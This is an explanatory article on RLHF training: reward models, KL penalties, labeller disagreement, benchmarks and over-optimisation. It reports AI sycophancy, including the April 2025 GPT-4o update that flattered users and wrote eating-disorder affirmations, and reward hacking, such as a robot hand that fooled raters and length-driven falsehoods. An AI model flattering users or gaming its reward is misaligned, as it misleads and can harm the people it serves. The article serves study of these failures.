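# RLHF in high-stakes use: training stability, toxicity reduction and the safeguards added around the model

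## How RLHF works, and what stability, robustness and high stakes mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. People compare the model's answers, and developers train a second network to predict those comparisons. Reinforcement learning, which improves a system by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second network. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) described RLHF as the primary strategy for fine-tuning large language models before release. The paper listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the systems built with it.

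RLHF relies on people often finding it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one or define one in code. No simple program can score tact, for example, but a person who sees two replies can usually pick the more tactful one. Developers used this to make models more helpful and less offensive. Use in settings where one wrong answer can injure someone demands more of the model, and judging whether it is suitable requires knowing what the training does and does not change.

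### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses the prompt "Do you know who the South African president is?" as its running example. The prompt comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the answers of 21 language models.

A pretrained model has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Given a question, it might continue with an answer or with the next comment in a forum thread. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors write example answers, and the model trains on them until it normally responds in the same way. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage when it trained InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Developers then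 freeze one copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and continue training another, called the policy. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt. They differ because the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. In the PRISM record, one answer was "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second. Two different models wrote these answers, but in the standard pipeline the model in training writes both.

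Labellers give comparisons because numerical ratings proved inconsistent. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but found that good labellers used the scale differently from one another and that ratings drifted as the model changed. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

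These comparisons train the reward model. Developers usually take a copy of the language model, remove the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then tune this network so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people choose, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

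Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and to 88% if A scores two points higher. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the choice people made. If the network scores the Ramaphosa answer one point higher than the other answer, the loss on this comparison is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

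The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding five points to both leaves the prediction unchanged, and a score has no natural zero. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues pointed out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the added amount can even differ between prompts without changing any predicted preference. This matters for dangerous subjects because the comparison doesn't record whether either answer was acceptable. If both answers to a medical question are wrong, the labeller still picks the less bad one. A high reward means that people would probably prefer this answer to another answer to the same prompt, but it doesn't mean that the answer is safe.

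In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in answers that score better than expected and lowers it for those that score worse. Most early large systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. People don't judge the answers in this loop unless the developers collect more labels. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million answers through the loop but used at most 60,000 human judgements, a ratio of more than thirty to one.

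### What the training maximises

Training on reward alone can produce text that scores well and reads badly. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for positive sentiment and applied no other constraint, it wrote an exclamation mark followed by the same few words over and over. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the policy trains to maximise

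expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the answers the policy generates. An answer that the policy now gives ten times as often as the reference model did has about 2.3 × β points deducted from its reward. The penalty preserves some variety in the answers. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, which limits over-optimisation, where scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

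This objective has an exact solution:

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Lowering the coefficient β makes differences in reward count for more and lets the policy move further from the reference model.

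Suppose the reference model answers "Ramaphosa" 20% of the time and "Zuma" 80% of the time, and the reward model scores "Ramaphosa", the correct answer, two points higher. The best policy then gives the correct answer 40% of the time with β = 2, 65% with β = 1, and 93% with β = 0.5.

Even in the last case, the wrong answer still has a 7% probability. If the reference model could give an answer, no finite difference in reward will reduce that answer's probability to zero. Casper and colleagues describe the same relationship in terms of Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and note that biases in the starting model can persist in the finished one.

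Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Training instead approaches the solution by sampling, and may stop short of it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model with a known reward. After two million sampled continuations, the trained model was still significantly short of that optimum, though longer training largely closed the gap. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model or a sampling loop.

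### From video games to chat assistants

The approach first worked at scale on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which they preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. Christiano and colleagues compared the learned reward to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better.

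Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train the model to continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style. It did less well at summarising, where after 60,000 comparisons it mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers had been told to penalise inaccuracy but had no instructions about copying, and they preferred these summaries to ones written by people.

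Ouyang and colleagues then moved from single tasks to instructions in general, with GPT-3 and about 40 contractors. Labellers preferred answers from the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The team wrote that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and researchers, and did not present these as human values in general.

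Language models are now trained on rewards that a program can check as well as on human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program tests whether a mathematical answer matches or whether code passes its tests, and the result replaces the reward model's score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and a learned reward model has flaws that the policy can exploit. It reserves learned reward models for work such as open-ended helpfulness. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise limits checkable rewards to tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematics and coding. Liu, Shi and Sun consider the two methods complementary, since a checker usually captures a narrow part of quality and does not directly measure helpfulness,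 safety or tone.

RLHF can also use human judgements indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes an RLHF stage but collects no new human labels for it. The recipe takes prompts from a public dataset and scores the policy's answers with an openly available reward model. Training on the unfiltered prompts noticeably weakened other abilities, especially coding. We cannot tell from one open recipe how the largest laboratories divide their training between human feedback and programs that check answers. But programs cannot check most of the judgements that medicine and counselling require, so the quality of preference training remains important for those uses.

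### Stability and robustness

Training is stable when the model improves steadily without collapsing and a repeat run with a different random seed gives a similar result. Ziegler and colleagues saw mild instability when runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. To make the runs comparable, they adjusted β during training to keep that distance near a target.

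A trained model is robust if it still behaves as intended on unfamiliar, unusual or hostile inputs. Training curves show little about robustness because they record performance on prompts the developers chose. Testing for it requires a deliberate search for inputs on which the finished model fails.

Stable training can still produce a model that isn't robust. Casper and colleagues cite policies that were "superhuman" at their tasks but failed catastrophically against opponents designed to exploit them. They stress that this can happen even when the reward signal is perfect and the policy copes with a wide range of ordinary situations. Language models trained with RLHF have been similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's trained restrictions.

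Optimisation can work well and still train a model towards the wrong objective. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model's text stayed fluent, but it quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, even from innocent openings, because labellers had instructions to give such text very low ratings. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The failure came from a mistake in the objective rather than a lack of robustness, since it occurred on ordinary inputs too.

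Stability still matters for safety because, if two runs of the same recipe produce models that behave differently, careful testing of one is poor evidence about the other.

### High-stakes use

A use is high-stakes when a single rare failure can do serious or irreversible harm. The same model can have both low-stakes and high-stakes uses, such as helping with a wedding speech and answering a question about insulin. RLHF maximises expected reward, which is an average, so a model can improve on average and still make a rare but terrible error. Casper and colleagues judged that RLHF seems to improve average performance but that its effect on worst-case behaviour is unclear. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that safety-critical applications may require stronger guarantees than an average improvement, and they name healthcare as one field where this will matter.

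A nurse might ask a hospital's AI assistant how much of a drug to give a small child, and the model might write milligrams where it should write micrograms, a thousandfold error. The reply would have the same layout and assured tone as earlier correct ones. A labeller without clinical training could easily prefer it to a clumsier answer with the right unit.

In crisis counselling, a model may fail by leaving something out. A person who is thinking about suicide may only hint at it while talking about work or money. A warm reply that misses the hint might please a rater who reads only that reply, but leave the person without help when they need it.

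An agent with access to live systems, such as a company's customer database, raises a different difficulty because its output is an action, which can take effect before anyone reviews it. For example, an engineer might tell the agent to delete old test records, and it might also delete real accounts with similar names. Whether the company can undo the damage depends on its backups and the permissions it gave the agent, and RLHF doesn't change either of these.

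## Errors in human feedback and in the reward model

A reward model learns from people's choices between responses, so their mistakes affect its scores. It can also score responses incorrectly even when all those choices were sound, because many different scoring rules fit the same comparisons.

### Disagreement between labellers

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, two labellers comparing the same pair of answers chose the same one 72.6% of the time. The team considered this quite high for such a complex task, and researchers on an earlier summarising project had agreed with each other at about the same rate. To save money, however, the team had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so it usually couldn't tell whether another labeller would have chosen differently.

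By a rough calculation, about one label in six may be wrong. Suppose every pair has one better answer, and each labeller independently finds it with probability p. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 72.6% of the time, p is about 0.84. Even a perfect reward model would then match only 84% of the labels. The InstructGPT reward models matched 72.4%, about as well as one labeller predicts another, and 69.6% for labels from people whose data was not used in training.

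Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but much real disagreement isn't random. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, examined datasets in which several people had judged the same answers. In one, people took opposite sides on which answer was better overall in 45.6% of the pairs. In another, where people rated single answers from 0 to 4, about 24% of the answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The share was almost the same for correctness, which is more worrying because factual questions leave less room for taste. People agreed far more about harm, and their judgements of harmlessness were fully consistent on 87% of examples. That is encouraging for safety training, although people agree easily when an answer contains nothing harmful.

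A single score per answer hides these differences and favours the majority's judgement. Casper and colleagues give an example with two types of answer. Labellers always rate type A as 1. They rate type B as 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value in the other 60% and rate it 0. Labellers will then prefer A in most comparisons, even though B's average rating is 4. A medical answer with an important warning could lose in this way if most labellers skim past the warning.

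Some errors come from the instructions given to labellers, and collecting more labels under the same instructions won't remove them. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that too many unpredictable factors were involved. The team also had labellers prioritise helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Such data would be wrong for training a medical assistant, which should put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

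Casper and colleagues point out that paying labellers per example, as companies often do, encourages them to cut corners, and that some knowledge workers now pass their tasks to chatbots.

### How style becomes score

A reward model learns to respond to any feature of the text that helps predict people's choices, and it cannot look up whether an answer is true. Developers want it to reward some of these features, such as following the instruction. Length, a confident tone and agreement with the user also tend to go with approval, but they don't make an answer correct. For example, if the longer answers in the training data are usually more complete, the model can reduce its loss by scoring longer answers higher. This works on most of the training pairs but fails when a long answer is wrong.

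In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found such failures when they examined the test pairs on which their reward models and the labellers differed most. They trained one model on Chinese comparisons and another on English ones. In the Chinese pairs, the answer that the reward model scored higher was notably longer and usually contained made-up information. One prompt asked who Zou Kai was. The answer that people preferred correctly described him as a Chinese gymnast, born in Sichuan in 1988, who had won world and Olympic titles. The reward model gave a much higher score to a longer answer that wrongly said he was born in Hunan in 1981 and competed at the Sydney Olympics, when he was actually twelve.

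In the English pairs, the reward model gave low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information. One user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. The labeller preferred a reply that asked for more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that sounded helpful and described the dish wrongly. This example is less clear-cut because the preferred reply was rambling and gave no recipe either. Zheng and colleagues picked the worst disagreements, so their examples show the direction of the errors but not how common they are.

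The same team concluded that a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose, is not enough to judge how well it will work in training. Accuracy rose quickly and almost levelled off after 200 of the 1,000 training steps. But PPO with the 200-step reward model gave unsatisfactory results, even though its accuracy was comparable to that of the fully trained one. The team also used the reward model's weights as the starting point for the critic, the network that predicts the reward still to come, so a poor critic may account for part of the result.

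A reward model's accuracy is probably an imperfect measure of how useful it is for training. Accuracy measures only how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, whereas PPO also uses the size of the difference. A reward model could rank most pairs correctly and still give one fluent falsehood an enormous score. Developers also measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but the policy soon writes different ones as it trains.

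### Reward-model benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a newer, harder test of reward models, with 1,865 prompts in six areas. Most of the prompts are real user questions that no benchmark had used before. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one acceptable answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the earlier RewardBench. The table shows the best reward model and two general language models prompted to act as judges.

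| Percentage score | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Average of all six areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 76.5 |

Developers have released stronger models since then, so these scores do not mark the current limit, but they show that a reward model with a good average can be much weaker in some areas than in others. The best reward model gave its top score to an inaccurate answer on about 15% of the factual questions. It did much better on safety, but that part of the benchmark tests whether it favours the right decision to help or refuse, not whether it can recognise a wrong drug dose.

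Reward models also have difficulty predicting the choices of real users. *DualEval* (2026) reports how often two reward models agreed with users in 891 comparisons where the users' choice was clear. A publicly available model agreed 57% of the time on coding and 71% on maths, where chance would give 50%. A proprietary model agreed 72% to 88% of the time, depending on the subject.

Whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the finished policy depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues first tried best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers (16 in this case) and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

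They then ran PPO with 17 reward models. The benchmark helped identify the poor ones, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models did not help at all, because they came from a different line of models than the policy. The team advises developers to train their own reward model using a top model's recipe, since the downloaded model may not suit their policy. They consider accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

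Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users, compared its ranking of reward models with the ranking of the policies they produced under PPO. The correlation was 0.37, and for two rival benchmarks it was 0.14 and 0.03. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a finding that accuracy on RMB, a benchmark with 49 real-world scenarios, correlates only weakly with the quality of the resulting alignment. A hospital's supplier therefore can't rely on a leaderboard to choose a reward model, and has to train a policy and examine its answers.

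### Which errors better methods can fix

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. They call a problem tractable if developers could address it by doing RLHF better. Developers could overcome a fundamental problem only with a method that is no longer RLHF, so they must either avoid RLHF for that task or compensate with other safeguards. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. For example, they count careless mistakes as tractable because better working conditions and checks reduce them, even though no team can eliminate them.

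Errors caused by missing information are also tractable. In one experiment the paper describes, people watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because this looked the same as reaching for it. A second camera angle might have solved the problem.

Casper and colleagues consider people's poor judgment of hard tasks a fundamental problem. In one experiment they cite, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a language model. Other work found that programmers overlooked security flaws introduced by an AI coding assistant. Better pay or clearer instructions would not give people the ability to judge such tasks well.

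The paper also treats the fact that people can be misled as a fundamental problem. If people rate a confident wrong answer higher than a hesitant correct one, training will encourage confidence, even if no one made a careless mistake.

Later work suggests that better methods can reduce some errors. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that gives each answer a range of plausible scores, with a wide range indicating uncertainty. When they set aside the 30% of harmlessness comparisons with the most uncertain scores, the model's accuracy on the rest rose from 74.0% to 78.5%. Developers could send the uncertain cases to human experts, but the model would still be wrong on more than a fifth of the rest. Another approach combines several reward models, on the theory that they won't all make the same mistake. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes that such combinations handle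 unfamiliar text better but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit.

For tasks that people judge badly, developers can ask another model to judge the answers or point out their faults. The *RewardBench 2* results suggest that this can help. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct maths answer 90% of the time, and many human labellers could not follow college-level calculus well enough to do the same. It scored lower on factual questions, so the advantage does not extend to every subject.

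However, a benchmark can only include questions whose answers are known. Malik and colleagues used programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions. For maths, they took a majority vote among models and then verified every item by hand. Their results therefore support using AI judges where checking is possible but slow or expensive. They are weak evidence about tasks where no person or program can establish the answer, which are the tasks Casper and colleagues mainly had in mind.

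Whether AI judges could prove the paper wrong also depends partly on how RLHF is defined. If a model replaces the human judge, as when it gives feedback by applying written rules, the method is no longer RLHF in the paper's sense. But a developer will care more about whether the model's mistakes differ from those of the people it replaces. A model that itself learned from human approval may be misled by the same confident tone that misleads people.

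### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong or agreement could harm them. Raters may reward it because people like to hear that they are right. Casper and colleagues report that RLHF has not fixed sycophancy and sometimes makes it worse, but they say it is unclear how much of it RLHF causes. In medicine, sycophancy could lead a model to endorse a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis.

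In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them.

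OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of how the April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how memory was used and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

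The weight of a signal can decide which answer scores higher overall. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a candid one on the primary signal and two points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, the candid answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI did not disclose the real weights.

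The update passed most of the checks before release. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, and those tests did not stop the update either.

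OpenAI then chose the good figures over its testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to give answers users liked. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that if developers use human approval both to train a system and to evaluate it, the training and the evaluation will tend to fail together.

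The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published that week.

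In its short account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had criticised that account as "relatively thin", but he welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts how much of the change came from the thumbs signal.

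OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test results look good. It planned an additional trial with volunteers for some updates. These changes improve the checks around RLHF without changing the method, so they address the tractable side of the problem. Users can still prefer an answer that is bad for them, and the company noted that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

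## What happens when the reward model is optimised too hard

Errors in a reward model do more damage the harder developers optimise a policy against it. At first the policy's answers improve along with their scores, but with over-optimisation the answers stop improving or get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples but not on new ones. An over-optimised policy may score well on new prompts too, but its scores no longer track what people want.

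### How one scoring error takes over

The exact solution of the training objective shows how quickly an error can spread. Suppose the reference model gives a certain bad answer 1% of the time. The reward model wrongly gives that answer 2 points and gives every other answer 0. For a KL penalty with coefficient β, the solution gives:

P(bad answer) = 0.01 × e^(2/β) / (0.01 × e^(2/β) + 0.99)

| β | Multiplier e^(2/β) | Probability of the bad answer |
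|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The jump between the last two rows occurs because the penalty has a maximum. A policy that always gave the bad answer would give it 100 times as often as the reference model, so its KL divergence would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). At β = 0.5 the penalty for this policy is 2.3 points, more than the 2 points the answer receives, so the best policy gives the answer only some of the time. At β = 0.2 the penalty is only 0.9 points, so the best policy gives the bad answer almost always.

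The bad answer can become common even if it is rare in the reference model. If the reference model gave it once in a million times, the best policy would give it 2% of the time at β = 0.2 and 99.8% at β = 0.1. A developer who tested the reference model on a few thousand prompts would probably not have seen it.

Real training can stop well short of the optimum, and a real reward model makes many errors of different sizes in both directions. Researchers therefore can't use the formula to predict when a given training run will start to go wrong, and have had to measure it instead.

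### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge answers from many points in many training runs, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" model, the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxy models and used the gold model to check how much of each gain was real.

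They compared two ways of optimising: best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks one of n answers, and reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

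reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors lower the gold score as the distance grows.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

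If α were three times β in both formulas, best-of-n sampling would peak at a KL divergence of about 2 nats and reinforcement learning at about 55. The fitted constants differ between the methods, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. A developer therefore can't apply a KL limit that worked for one method to another.

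Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fitted when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable at very short distances, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α stayed about the same. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not help. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

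The gold score falls only if errors in the proxy score grow as the answers change. Gao and colleagues give the example of a learned preference for length, which can push the policy to write answers so long that extra length no longer means better quality. Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. If half the variation in a normally distributed proxy score is independent noise, half of any gain in that score is still real, so quality rises.

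The KL penalty did less than its usual justification suggests. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs and varied it in a separate experiment. Adding a penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the best gold score at that divergence. The penalty made the policy stop closer to the reference model, much as ending training early would have. The team cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

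Other experiments have found the same rise and fall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it under PPO with a different family of models. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the policy's score from the first model no longer raised its score from the second.

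The gold-model design measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, so it misses any gap between the labels and what people need. If labellers prefer a confident wrong answer, a gold model trained on their choices will score that answer as an improvement.

### How far more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. If developers have M comparisons and allow the policy a KL divergence of at most K, the improvement they can obtain grows roughly as

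√min(log M, K)

The reasoning treats optimisation as picking the best item from a random sample. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best of m answers exceeds the average by an amount that grows roughly as the square root of log m. Always choosing the best of m equally likely answers takes a KL divergence of log m, so the KL limit, K, restricts how selective the policy can be. The data restrict it too, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest. The lower of these two limits determines the possible gain. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in step with log M, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

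To test the part of the formula that concerns data, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the one from InstructGPT. They trained proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. A curve based on √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and still explained about 95% after they added realistic noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

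The evidence for slow growth is stronger than for this exact curve. Formulas in which the gain grew with M or its square root fitted much worse, but plain log M fitted almost as well as this curve, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

Extra data of the same kind brings diminishing returns. If the data-limited gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, increasing M from 300,000 to 3 million would raise the gain by only about 9%, because the natural logarithm rises only from 12.6 to 14.9. Doubling the gain from its level at 300,000 comparisons would require log M to be four times as large, which means about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. These estimates ignore the constant that the fitted curves also include.

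Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. They did not train a policy or use human labels, and they leave both to future work. Their theory also assumes that developers choose which answers to compare before they know anything about the rewards, so little can be concluded from it about the value of new comparisons aimed at a policy's current mistakes.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

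Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can also be over-optimised, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings of β. GPT-4 then judged how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

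For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. At low β, which allows the policy to move far from the reference model, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

Part of the explanation is that the comparisons constrain the policy only loosely. DPO's loss depends on how much more the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls by a larger factor. Researchers have often observed this. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not appear in any comparison.

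The loss function affects how severe over-optimisation is. DPO's loss keeps decreasing as the gap between the two answers widens, so there is always some pressure to widen it, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap. In these experiments IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and with the largest model it showed little or none. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately under all three methods. Correcting for length did not solve the problem, which suggests that length was only one of the features involved.

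Developers could not have spotted the decline from their training statistics. Under DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones had little or no relation to the quality of its output. Under IPO there was a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

### Reward errors that defeat the KL penalty

The KL penalty relies on the assumption that a policy close to the reference model can't gain much from the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that whether this assumption holds depends on how common extreme errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but still occur, whereas in a light-tailed one, such as the normal distribution, their probability falls off so quickly that they practically never do.

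If the reward model mistakenly gives 1,000 points to one in a million of the reference model's answers, a policy that produces such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats. If the error is instead a million points on one answer in a trillion, a policy can gain the same 10 points by producing such an answer once in 100,000 times, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy's average reward can be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence approaches zero and its true quality is no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

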